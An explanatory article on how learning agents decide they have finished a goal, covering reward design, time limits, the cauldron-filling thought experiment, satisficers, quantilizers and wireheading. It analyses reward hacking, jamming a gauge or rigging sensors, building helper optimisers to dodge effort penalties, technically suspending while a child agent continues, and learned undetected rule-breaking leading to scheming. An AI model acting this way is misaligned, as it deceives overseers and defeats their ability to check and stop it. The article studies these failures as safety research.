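# Deciding when a learning agent has finished its goal: effort signals and checkable outcomes

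## What it means for an agent to finish a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Everything the agent acts on is its *environment*. At each step, the agent receives some description of the environment's state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent chooses its actions using a learned rule called its *policy*, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. An *episode* is one run at a task, from the start to whatever ends it, such as a game of chess or an afternoon's work on a software bug. These terms also apply to an agent built around a language model, where an action is a message or a command to a tool.

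Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A *discount*, written γ and set between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once more for every step of delay, so the total that the agent learns to maximise (the *return*) is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives on the hundredth step adds about 0.37 to the return. When an episode ends, the usual convention puts the agent in a state that it can never leave and where every further reward is zero. This convention sets the value of ending the episode, and a good deal of bad stopping behaviour follows from it.

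An agent trained on reward has no goal in the everyday sense of something it can finish. The designer writes a rule for assigning rewards and hopes that a policy that collects a lot of reward also does the job. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the belief that reward can express every goal among three implicit assumptions that the field should loosen. Reward makes it hard to decide when an agent has finished, because the return can usually be a bit larger, whereas a task such as putting a cup on a shelf is either done or not.

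### Reached, ended, claimed

Suppose a designer gives a robot two minutes to put a cup on a shelf. The cup can come to rest on the shelf, the episode can end, and the robot can announce that it has finished, using a stop action or a message saying "done" (a *completion claim*). Any of these events can happen without the others, but people treat them as one because in a good run they happen within a second of one another.

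Leaving the clock aside for a moment, there are four combinations:

| | The agent claims completion | The agent makes no claim |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is on the shelf | Correct claim | *Missed completion* |
| The cup is not on the shelf | *Premature completion* | Work still in progress, or an admitted failure |

Premature completion means ending the run or claiming success before reaching the goal, and missed completion means reaching the goal but failing to recognise it or to stop. After a premature claim, somebody receives unfinished work labelled as finished. When an agent misses completion, the work is at least done, but the agent wastes steps and sometimes undoes the result. For example, a robot might pick a cup up again to straighten it and drop it.

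An episode can end in any of the table's cases. The two minutes can run out with the cup on the shelf and no signal from the robot, or with the cup in mid-air, and a log that records only "episode over" doesn't distinguish between them.

### What can end a goal

The simplest stopping rule is a time limit or a budget, such as 1,000 steps, three attempts, or 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Each is an *effort signal*, a measure of what the agent has used. Effort is easy to measure and a budget always runs out, so the rule guarantees that the run stops, but it gives no information about the cup.

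A designer can instead use a quantity inside the agent that should track success, such as a hunger level that falls or a confidence score that rises. This *satisfaction signal* is closer to the goal than a step count because it is designed to change when things go well. But the agent may find a way to change it directly, as happens with needs that the agent can reset. *Reward tampering*, called wireheading in older texts, means changing the reward process or its inputs instead of doing the task.

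Sutton and Barto require that a goal lie outside the agent's direct control and that the agent be able to measure its success explicitly and often. These requirements are in tension because the agent measures success through a sensor or a number that lies somewhere between the outcome and the agent's policy. The closer that signal is to the policy, the easier it tends to be to change without changing the outcome. By convention, the field draws the agent's boundary at the limit of its control, not at its casing, so a battery gauge inside a robot counts as part of the environment if the robot's actions cannot directly set it. That condition depends on how the robot is engineered, and it may not hold.

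A run can also end when the agent claims it has finished, as when a coding assistant writes that the bug is gone and hands control back to the user. The agent can base this claim on everything it has observed, which may be more than anyone else has seen. But training that rewards such claims will produce more of them, whether or not they are true.

Something other than the agent, such as a weighing scale, a proof checker or a person with a list, can also check the result. A result that can be checked this way is a *verifiable outcome*, and the procedure that decides whether the goal is finished is a *completion check* (papers also call it a verifier, a gate or an evaluator). A check can wrongly pass unfinished work (a *false accept*) or refuse finished work (a *false reject*). Designers often combine stopping rules, using a check to recognise success and a budget to stop the agent if it never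 succeeds.

### Target states and success metrics

The word "goal" can mean two different things, which causes some of the confusion about when an agent has finished. A *target state* is a state of the world that the agent acts to bring about, such as the cup being on the shelf. A *success metric* is a quantity that measures how well things are going and that learning increases, such as the reward or a test score. An agent usually pursues a target state because training on some metric led it to, and that state may not be the one the designer intended.

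A goal defined by a target state is finished when that state holds, but a goal defined by a metric has no finishing point until somebody picks a threshold. Most models stop learning once they go into use, so the reward function that shaped the policy plays no part when the agent decides that it has finished. The agent is left with behaviour that tended to come shortly before the reward during training.

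*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward as written without doing what the designer wanted. If a designer rewards a chess program for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

A popular attempt to tie the metric to the target, at least for language models, is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Here a fixed procedure computes the reward, in place of a human rater or a second model trained to imitate one. The training set pairs each question with a known answer or a test. The model writes a solution, and a verifier compares the final answer with the known one. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the term to two works of 2024, DeepSeekMath and *Tulu 3* (2024), the second of which is a recipe for training open language models. In *Tulu 3* a correct answer earns a fixed reward and a wrong one earns zero; *Adaptive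 Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which a wrong answer earns a negative reward. Following *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where *y* is the model's answer, *y\** is the known one, and the second term is a penalty, of weight β, for drifting away from the model that training started from. The method needs a domain where a machine can do the checking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists mathematics (by symbolic computation), code (by running tests), formal logic, factual questions with an entry in a database, and games.

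How well ground-truth rewards prevent reward hacking is less clear than some descriptions suggest. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that anchoring the reward to ground truth effectively eliminates the risk, since a model cannot trick a compiler. The same survey then warns of solutions that pass verification while satisfying "the letter of the code but not the spirit", which is reward hacking by the usual definition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* makes a more careful claim, that a deterministic verifier removes the errors of a learned reward model and the only failure left is a solution that passes without being correct.

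A check can also reject correct answers. *Tulu 3* reports that models often put their answers to a set of competition mathematics problems in the wrong format, and that a more forgiving way of extracting the answers sometimes raised the score by up to 10 points, with no change in the models' mathematics. Even when a check is exact, the score it measures is not the goal itself. In the same work, runs that drifted further from the starting model typically ended with lower average scores across benchmarks. Some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4% on grade-school word problems, against 87.6% for the version the team chose, but tended to do worse on other benchmarks.

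### Paying for time

A verifier of this kind gives one reward, at the end. Designers of robots and games often also add a small reward or penalty at every step, to keep a robot upright or make it hurry, and these can add up to outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

If a goal needs 10 steps and gives a reward of 1 on the tenth, with a discount factor of 0.99, finishing is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. Never finishing is worth 0, so the agent finishes.

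If the agent also receives a reward of 0.05 on every step, ten steps add about 0.48 after discounting, which raises the return for finishing to about 1.39. But an agent that never finishes receives 0.05 forever, for a discounted return of 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, so the best policy is to stall. If each step instead carries a penalty of 0.15, the ten penalties total about 1.43 after discounting, and the return for finishing falls to about −0.52. An agent that can end the episode early gets −0.15 by quitting on the first step, which is a higher return than finishing, so its best policy is to give up.

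| Reward per step | Finish in 10 steps | Never finish | Quit on the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.05 | 1.39 | 5.00 | 0.05 |
| −0.15 | −0.52 | −15.00 | −0.15 |

Both agents follow the best policy for the rewards as written. The problem in each case is that the reward is zero after the episode ends. Ending is therefore worse than continuing when each step gives a positive reward, and better when each step gives a negative one.

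On the final step, an agent can finish for a single reward of 1 or stall for later rewards worth γc / (1 − γ), where *c* is the reward per step. At this discount, stalling is worth more once *c* exceeds about 0.0101, however long the goal takes. A per-step penalty can be larger before it changes the agent's best choice, since quitting a ten-step goal beats finishing it only when the penalty exceeds about 0.107. For a 50-step goal that limit falls to about 0.016, so a penalty that usefully hurries an agent through a short goal can make it abandon a long one.

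(Taking away the step rewards and the discount together doesn't work either. An agent that gets 1 for leaving a maze, undiscounted, gets the same 1 after ten steps or ten thousand, and has no reason to hurry.)

### Survival bias

All of this happened in practice, in algorithms whose designers had not intended to reward agents for taking more time. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined a family of imitation learning methods. An expert demonstrates a task and the agent attempts it. A network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's moves from the agent's and gives each move a score *D* between 0 and 1, which is high when the move looks like the expert's. The agent's reward is a function of *D*. One common choice, −log(1 − *D*), is always positive, while another, log *D*, is always negative. The choice of formula therefore rewards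 or penalizes the agent for each additional step, whatever the discriminator has learned.

The smallest example from Kostrikov and colleagues has three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes straight through. A looping agent goes to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. With the positive formula and the discriminator values they work out (about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the last and close to 0 for the move back), the direct route returns about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06, so the loop scores higher as an imitation of the expert than the expert's own route. They add that work on reward design had already described this sort of looping in 1999.

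The positive bias can also make a method look better than it is. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. Kostrikov and colleagues left the discriminator untrained, so that it gave 0.5 to every move, and used no demonstrations. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, because it received a positive reward for every step it stayed up. The same formula failed on tasks where the agent should be penalized for taking longer. A simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block, or push one block against another, completely failed to learn the task from 600 human demonstrations.

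They fixed this by marking the state after the end with a flag and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it, as for any other state, instead of assuming that the reward is zero. The discriminator then rewards having finished if the expert finishes quickly, because that resembles the expert's behavior, but not if the expert keeps going. With that change, the arm learned quickly from human demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two failures *survival bias* and *termination bias*. It found that the method can have trouble learning when a task can also end without being completed, such as when the cup is dropped on the floor.

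Training with verifiable rewards avoids the problem more crudely. In its basic form, it scores only the final answer, with no reward or penalty for the steps before it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* notes the drawback, which is a sparse signal of zeros and ones.

### Time-outs and true endings

A separate mistake is for the learning algorithm to treat a time limit as a true ending. Most training runs have a time limit, which stops the agent from wandering forever and gives it fresh starting points. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed the problems this mistake causes in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*.

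Many algorithms keep an estimate *v* of each state's value, meaning the return to expect from there on. They update it from the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state *s′*, a method known as *bootstrapping*. At a true ending nothing follows, so only the reward counts:

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a true ending} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

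Suppose a time limit stops a robot mid-stride and the algorithm applies the upper line, which gives the robot's future a value of zero. When the robot next passes through the same position with time left, the algorithm applies the lower line. Its estimate of the position's value settles between the two results and is wrong in both situations.

How to handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task. If it is, the agent needs to see how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues give a two-state example in which the agent can stay put for a reward of 0, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best policy is to wait and jump at the last moment. An agent that cannot see how much time remains cannot learn this policy, and its best option is never to jump. If the time limit is only a convenience for training, the algorithm should bootstrap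 at the time-out, as though the run had continued.

They tried both repairs on a small grid with 50 points in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner, a penalty of 1 per move, and three steps per episode. The standard agent always went toward the nearest corner, even when it could not get there in three steps. The agent whose input included the remaining time stayed where it was if both corners were out of reach. The agent that bootstrapped at time-outs learned to head for the 50 points, which is the right policy when no real limit exists.

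When the Hopper robot could see the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gains distance if the episode really ends then, but otherwise the robot just falls. With bootstrapping at time-outs, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, even though its training episodes lasted only a few hundred steps. A version that couldn't see the clock and was trained without discounting learned the stalling policy again, standing still to collect its bonus for staying alive.

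Software has since changed to match. Gym, a widely used library of training environments since replaced by Gymnasium, used to return a single flag, `done`, which meant only that the environment needed a reset. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, many programs always treated it as a true ending. In July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" handled the difference correctly (DQN is a standard learning algorithm). From version 0.26, the library returns two flags. `terminated` means that the task itself ended, and `truncated` means that something outside the task, such as a training time limit, cut the run short. The Farama Foundation rejected designs that would have let old code keep running, because its users would never have learned that it was wrong.

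Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* now gives the rule that Pardo and colleagues argued for, which is to bootstrap after a truncation but not after a termination. Under this rule, reaching a time limit that is part of the task counts as a termination, and the agent should be shown the remaining time. The flags still do not separate success from failure. Gymnasium's examples of termination are task success, task failure and a robot falling down, so a designer cannot tell from `terminated` whether the agent reached its goal.

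## A bounded task in theory: filling a cauldron and then stopping

A Gymnasium environment ends an episode by its own rules. Outside a training library, an agent often has to decide for itself when it has done enough. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have asked how a very capable agent would decide this if its goal looked easy to finish, such as filling one cauldron with water. Several concluded that it might never stop, based on an argument that relies only on ordinary decision theory.

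The agents in this argument maximise *expected utility*. A *utility function* assigns a number to each way the world could turn out. For each available plan, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability under that plan and adds up the results, then carries out the plan with the highest total. If success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, the total is the probability of success. This is an idealisation, and a trained policy may only roughly behave this way.

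### Recounting the paperclips

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would turn everything within reach into paperclips or paperclip factories. Bostrom argues that even an AI told to make only a million may well carry on after reaching that number. A reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, since it may have miscounted, or its memory of making the paperclips may be false. It can discover and correct a failure only if it continues, so "counting and recounting the paperclips" has a higher expected utility than halting. Bostrom calls the result *infrastructure profusion*, in which the agent converts more and more of the world into equipment for making sure it has achieved a small goal.

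The size of the number makes no difference. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, tells the same story with ten paperclips.

People don't behave like this, mostly because they want other things. Someone who has counted ten paperclips twice would rather have lunch than count them again. The argument therefore applies only to an agent with a single goal, or at least one whose other goals don't compete for the same resources. Bostrom also allows exceptions, such as an agent whose goal includes a penalty for affecting the world too widely.

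A fixed deadline also helps. If the million paperclips have to exist at midnight, nothing the agent does after midnight can change whether they did. "As soon as possible" is not a fixed deadline, because an agent that has fetched a pint of milk as fast as it could may still keep checking long afterward that it was milk. Even with a fixed deadline, a capable agent could do a lot in the hours before it.

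### The broom

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on aligning advanced AI, uses an example from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) treats the spell as a computer program. Mickey writes a function that scores outcomes. The program searches through the broom's possible actions, predicts the score each would lead to, and outputs an action with a high expected score.

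Soares finds two faults in this program. First, the score leaves out everything else that Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. Second, the program maximises the *expected* score, so a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full can still raise that score, while following its instructions, if it has resources to spare. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. This second fault is harder to see because the goal looks modest. The broom gets no extra points for extra water, so it seems to have no incentive to overfill.

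Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses the same story to define the kind of goal Mickey wanted the broom to have. A *task* is a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. "As many paperclips as possible" has none of these limits. The entry then gives the broom a goal that seems to have all three. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm and 0 otherwise. The goal concerns one cauldron, ends at 1 pm, and has a maximum utility of 1.

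The goal of filling the cauldron still fails as a task because it sets no limit on effort. Under Cromwell's rule, nobody should give a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a claim about the world, because then no evidence could ever change their mind. The broom therefore can't be certain that the cauldron is full, since its camera could be faulty or its memory corrupt. Another bucket makes success slightly more probable, so there can be an endless series of plans, each taking more effort than the last and scoring slightly higher by the broom's own measure. *Task (AI goal)* distinguishes the utility function, which has a ceiling, from the expected utility, which can approach that ceiling forever.

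A small example shows how this works. Suppose the broom has already poured some water and the probability that the cauldron is full after *e* more units of effort is

$$P(\text{full}) = 1 - 0.1 \times 2^{-e}$$

The probability that the cauldron is full is 0.9 with no more effort, and each further unit of effort halves the remaining probability that it isn't. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so an agent that maximises only this probability always prefers one more unit and stops only when it runs out of time, water or brooms.

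### A price on effort

The natural fix is to penalise effort, just as a per-step penalty encourages a reinforcement learning agent to finish sooner. If the penalty is 0.001 per unit of effort *e*, the broom maximises P(full) − 0.001*e*.

| Effort *e* | P(full) | Gain from the last unit | P(full) − 0.001*e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | | 0.9000 |
| 1 | 0.9500 | 0.0500 | 0.9490 |
| 2 | 0.9750 | 0.0250 | 0.9730 |
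| 3 | 0.9875 | 0.0125 | 0.9845 |
| 4 | 0.9938 | 0.0063 | 0.9898 |
| 5 | 0.9969 | 0.0031 | 0.9919 |
| 6 | 0.9984 | 0.0016 | 0.9924 |
| 7 | 0.9992 | 0.0008 | 0.9922 |

The broom stops after six units, when the probability that the cauldron is full is 0.9984, because a seventh unit would raise that probability by less than the charge per unit. The exact charge doesn't matter much. Dividing it by ten, to 0.0001, makes the broom stop after nine units, and multiplying it by ten makes it stop after three.

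The charge works so far, but it applies only to the effort that the designer counts. Suppose the broom can spend one unit on building a helper, a second machine that does its own fetching and raises P(full) to 0.9999. That plan scores 0.9999 − 0.001 = 0.9989, which beats 0.9924. The broom would choose it even if building the helper took seven units. The broom's counted effort is very low, and nothing limits how much effort the helper uses.

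A higher charge makes this worse. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 per unit increases the helper's margin over the best honest plan from about 0.006 to about 0.032. At 0.01, the broom's best honest plan is three units of carrying, which scores 0.9575, while the helper scores 0.9899. Above 0.05, the broom carries no buckets itself, but it still builds the helper until the charge nears 0.1.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes this loophole in much more capable systems. A clever enough person who sincerely wants to avoid unreasonable effort might still build an artificial intelligence to do the job, because that is easier and takes only a bounded amount of work. According to the entry, an agent's measured effort should include the optimising done by anything it creates, so that building a hard optimiser counts as optimising hard. The entry gives no formula for this measure, which would have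 to distinguish a helper from a bucket with a hole in it, and from a thermostat, which also pushes part of the world towards a target.

Soares found a similar loophole in the instruction to stop. Suppose that pressing a button changes the broom's goal from "fill the cauldron" to "suspend operations". A broom that isn't sure whether anyone has pressed the button can score well either way by meeting the technical definition of suspension while a child agent keeps filling the cauldron.

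*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers a different penalty, which makes the agent's utility depend heavily on the parts of the world that make up its own thinking. Such a penalty could partly protect itself even if it measured effort crudely, because an agent penalized for thinking has less reason to think up ways around the penalty. The protection is weaker when evasion takes little thought. For example, an agent that finds a helper early in its search avoids all the thinking that filling the cauldron on its own would have taken.

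A designer could instead penalise side effects, so that the flooded workshop counts against the plan whoever causes the flood. But according to Arbital, an agent may minimise its impact as relentlessly as it once maximised the probability of a full cauldron. It would then search through strange plans to reduce the twentieth decimal place of its impact, where it would be most likely to exploit any flaw in how the designer measured impact. The hope in Arbital's entry is to combine a small goal and a penalty on impact with an agent that doesn't push either number to its limit.

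The limit on effort also has to apply to the agent's internal processes. Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes taskishness as trying to do only a bounded amount at every level of internal organisation. A broom with a modest goal might still contain a routine that reduces memory use as far as possible, which is the same kind of open-ended goal that the designer had removed from the broom as a whole.

### Good enough

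If maximising is the problem, the agent could instead accept any plan that meets some threshold. Such an agent is called a *satisficer*, and the obvious threshold here is a 0.95 probability of success. In the worked example, one unit of effort gives exactly that probability, so the broom can carry one unit's worth of water and stop.

The threshold has to apply to the probability as well as the outcome. A utility function that gives 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one treats every full cauldron as equally good, but the maximising broom still floods the workshop. With a threshold on expected utility, there is no longer an endless series of better plans. Arbital tentatively concludes that "fill the cauldron with at least 95% probability" counts as a task.

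But the rule only determines which plans are acceptable. One unit of carrying passes, and so do two units, twenty units and a flood. The helper also passes, at 0.9999. Telling the broom to take the passing plan that needs the least effort still leaves a tie, because one unit of carrying and one helper need the same effort. The broom's choice then depends on how it searches. If it tries simple plans first and accepts the first that passes, it fetches some water and stops. If it generates plans in some other order, the first to pass may be extreme.

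Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, raised the sharper objection that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. An agent that can rewrite its own program can consider the plan "become a maximiser of P(full)", which will very likely give a P(full) above 0.95. In Arbital's terms, a satisficer is *reflectively consistent*, because it approves of its own way of choosing and would build another satisficer, but it is not *reflectively stable*, because it approves equally of other ways of choosing, including maximisation. The change needn't be a major rewrite, because many planning steps involve picking one option from a ranked list, and taking the top one is as easy as taking any other that would do.

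This shows only that a satisficer could become a maximiser, since the threshold gives it no reason either to make the change or to avoid it. Arbital makes an exception for an agent whose every step follows a fixed, known satisficing procedure and that builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. Quite a lot of useful machinery fits that description, but a system that writes and runs its own software does not.

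Another, more ordinary problem with a threshold is premature completion. With a threshold of 0.95, the broom leaves the cauldron unfilled one time in twenty, even when its estimate is exactly right. If the broom is overconfident, it stops sooner and fails more often.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that falls between the satisficer and the maximiser. It starts from a baseline of what would tend to happen if it didn't optimise. In Arbital's account, the baseline is what would follow from a null action, and the agent aims for an outcome chosen at random from an upper part of that range, such as the top 1%.

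Suppose the baseline is a list of a thousand equally likely plans that an ordinary person might follow when asked to fill a cauldron, and one of them floods the workshop. A person picking from the list causes a flood with a probability of 0.001. The flooding plan gives the best chance of a full cauldron, so a maximiser always chooses it. A quantilizer set to the top 1% picks at random from the best ten plans, so it floods the workshop with a probability of 0.1.

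In general, if the quantilizer draws from the top fraction *q* of the baseline, no plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. That gives a bound on any harm that isn't negative:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{baseline}}[\text{harm}]$$

The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which plans are harmful, a guarantee that neither the effort charge nor the threshold provides. Arbital describes the same property as caution against an adversary. If an opponent could make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, but could lower the baseline's expected utility by only a limited amount, it would put the damage on outcomes that are rare under the baseline. The agent's best reply is to spread its choice over many outcomes, because the opponent could easily ruin an agent that aimed for only one unusual outcome.

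This also answers much of Armstrong's objection. Ordinary people filling cauldrons rarely build an unbounded optimiser, so that plan has a tiny probability in the baseline. The quantilizer can raise that probability by a factor of at most 100.

The same factor also limits how often a quantilizer chooses a good plan. If only one plan in ten thousand works, a quantilizer set to the top 1% succeeds at most one time in a hundred. It is therefore of little use for anything the baseline almost never achieves, which includes most of what people would want a very capable agent for. A related objection on Arbital is that if good long-run outcomes are improbable as things stand, a quantilizer would choose policies that fall short of them. A smaller *q* increases ability and weakens the guarantee by the same factor.

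The guarantee also depends on how safe the baseline is. If 1% of ordinary plans end in disaster, an agent that draws from the top 1% could cause disaster every time. If the agent draws again at each decision, as it would if it kept checking whether to stop, the factors multiply, so two draws at 1% can make a particular pair of choices up to 10,000 times as likely.

### The water and the gauge

All of these repairs use P(full), the agent's own estimate based on its sensor readings. A broom whose goal was a particular sensor reading could get it by tampering with the sensor. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau turned this problem into a thought experiment called the *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the world that lets the agent choose what it observes. They argued that a reinforcement learning agent would use the box to show itself the maximum reward.

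Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which goals create this incentive. In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state *s* of the world. A judge sees the true state and gives a reward. Before the reward reaches the agent it passes through a *delusion function* *d*, which is also part of the state. If the sensors are honest, *d* changes nothing, and if the agent has rigged them, *d* might turn every reward into a 1. They therefore split each state into two parts:

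$$s = (\check{s},\, d)$$

They call š the *inner state*, a confusing name because it means the real state behind the sensors, not the agent's mind or feelings. In their running example, š includes the position on a chessboard, and *d* is the condition of the agent's reward sensor.

Their reinforcement learning agent chooses the action with the highest expected observed reward. Their utility agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility of the resulting state:

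$$V_{\text{RL}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r \qquad\quad V_u(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

*B* stands for the agent's beliefs, so *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to state *s* if it takes action *a*. Only the first formula includes readings *r*, which the agent adds up.

In the broom's case, the cauldron could have a gauge that shows 1 for full and 0 for not full. The broom can spend its last unit of effort adding water, which raises the probability that the cauldron is full from 0.90 to 0.95, or jamming the gauge so that it always shows 1.

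| | Expected reading | Probability that the cauldron is full |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch water | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Jam the gauge | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A broom that maximises the gauge reading jams the gauge, while one that maximises the probability of a full cauldron fetches water. The second broom knows that a jammed gauge would show 1, but it judges the plan by what it believes now about the water, and jamming the gauge adds no water.

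Everitt and Hutter prove this for any utility function that depends only on the inner state. When u(*s*) = u(š), the delusion drops out of the sum, leaving

$$V_u(a) = \sum_{\check{s}} B(\check{s} \mid a)\,u(\check{s})$$

and the agent gains nothing by deluding itself. They compare the two agents to the two answers to Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, a philosophical thought experiment about a device that offers a lifetime of pleasant delusions. A reinforcement learning agent of their kind would plug itself in, and the utility agent would refuse.

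The condition on the utility function is essential. A goal about the state of the world doesn't by itself protect an agent from self-delusion, because the agent's sensors are part of the world too. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a utility function equal to *d*(u′(š)), where u′ generates the true reward. This is a function of the state, but it reaches its maximum when *d* turns everything into a 1, so an agent with this utility function rigs its sensor just as the reinforcement learning agent does. Similarly, an agent whose goal is to make the gauge show full can achieve it without filling the cauldron.

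They also have a result for goals that get this slightly wrong. If rigging the sensor can change the utility of any state by at most ε, it can change the value of any plan by at most ε. An error this small has little effect on large choices. If a jammed gauge is worth 0.01 in itself, jamming it is worth less than adding the first unit of water (0.05) or the third (0.0125), but more than adding the fourth (0.0063). An agent that keeps looking for improvements after the job is nearly done will eventually reach gains smaller than the error in its goal, and from then on jamming the gauge is worth more to it than adding water. A small flaw of this kind therefore matters much more in an agent that doesn't know when to stop.

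An agent with the right utility function is still not easy to build. The designer has to write the function down, and the agent has to evaluate it using its own representation of the world. If that representation is in a neural network, the designer may not be able to find the part that represents the water. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the designer only has to reward results.

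Everitt and Hutter therefore tried to keep rewards and remove the incentive to tamper. Their agent treats the reward as evidence about what the judge values. This alone does not remove the incentive, as they show with a chess agent that sees a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent deliberately loses, which is easier than winning, and rigs its sensor to report 1, it will become certain that the judge likes losing. Judged by that new belief, the plan is worth 1, so the agent prefers it to the neutral position.

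Their remedy is to let the agent take an action only if two predictions of the reward it will see agree in every state the action could lead to. One prediction uses everything the agent knows, including the state of its sensors, and the other uses only its beliefs about what the judge values. Rigging a sensor breaks this rule because the agent is certain of seeing a 1 but far from certain that the judge would give one. Without such actions, the agent has to judge losing by its original beliefs, which give an expected value of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, worse than 0. They give the example that deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't tell anyone that there is milk inside, although looking may.

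Everitt and Hutter tested this in a toy world with 20 states, made from five inner states and four kinds of sensor, one of which always reported the maximum reward of 3. The reinforcement learning agent always went to a state with that sensor. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an honest sensor. The test does little more than confirm the algebra, because the agent could move directly to any state and had a complete list of 10 possible utility functions. Everitt and Hutter call their results, which cover a single action and a single reward, a tentative starting point. They leave open how to give a realistic agent two sets of beliefs that agree whenever its sensors are honest. The agent also has no protection against someone else rigging its sensors, or against rigging them itself by accident.

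None of this determines when the agent should stop. The broom kept pouring even though its utility function had depended only on the real state of the cauldron from the beginning.

### Rewards that read thoughts

Everitt and Hutter's reinforcement learning agent predicts which plan will bring the highest reading and then follows it. An agent that has learned from rewards may not do this, according to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in *Reward Function Design*. The agents he describes judge a plan by a learned estimate of its value and see the actual reward only afterwards, and the estimate can differ from the reward. Many people avoid an addictive drug that they know would be pleasant, and some recovering addicts take medication that blocks the pleasure. Similarly, an agent might leave a delusion box alone because what it has learned to value doesn't include the box. This doesn't reassure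 Byrnes, because it is hard for a programmer to predict an agent that can edit its own rewards to suit its present values.

Byrnes's main argument is about rewards that depend only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He calls these rewards *behaviorist* and counts almost every reward function in the research literature as one. A designer who uses such a reward to penalise lying can penalise only the lies that somebody discovers, so "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" receive identical rewards throughout training. Sometimes the agent breaks a rule unnoticed, at first in small and arguable ways, and receives a slightly higher reward than it otherwise would have. Training strengthens whatever came before a higher reward, so the agent gradually learns that undetected rule-breaking is good. Byrnes expects this to end in *scheming*, where an agent behaves cooperatively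 while it looks for an opportunity to do something drastic.

The argument applies directly to completion claims, since a broom that Mickey rewards for saying "full" only has to say it convincingly. An outside check on the water helps, but the broom still earns the full reward whenever the check wrongly accepts its claim. Mickey can also withhold the reward until the cauldron has stood overnight without leaking. This catches more failures, but it gives the broom rarer and later rewards to learn from, and it still misses failures that no one ever discovers.

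Byrnes therefore wants rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking. He believes that human brains already work this way. If evolution had built in a penalty only for *seeing* a big spider, a person would soon learn to escape it by closing their eyes, which would act as a delusion box. If the penalty also depends on believing that a spider is nearby, it continues after the eyes close. Byrnes thinks that something similar lies behind pride and the wish for approval, because people can feel hurt by disapproval just from imagining what a friend would say. For the broom, such a reward would depend partly on whether it believes that the cauldron is full when it says so, and could penalise a lie that no inspection of the water would reveal.

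This partly contradicts Sutton and Barto's requirement that a goal lie outside the agent's direct control, because an agent has more control over its thoughts than over a cauldron. In Byrnes's account of pride, people give themselves small doses of imagined approval thousands of times a day, a satisfaction signal that takes no effort to produce. He also warns that long training fits an agent's motives too closely to the reward function, including its errors, and a device that reads thoughts will have errors. Stopping training earlier causes other problems, because the agent's motives then depend on the order in which it learned things.

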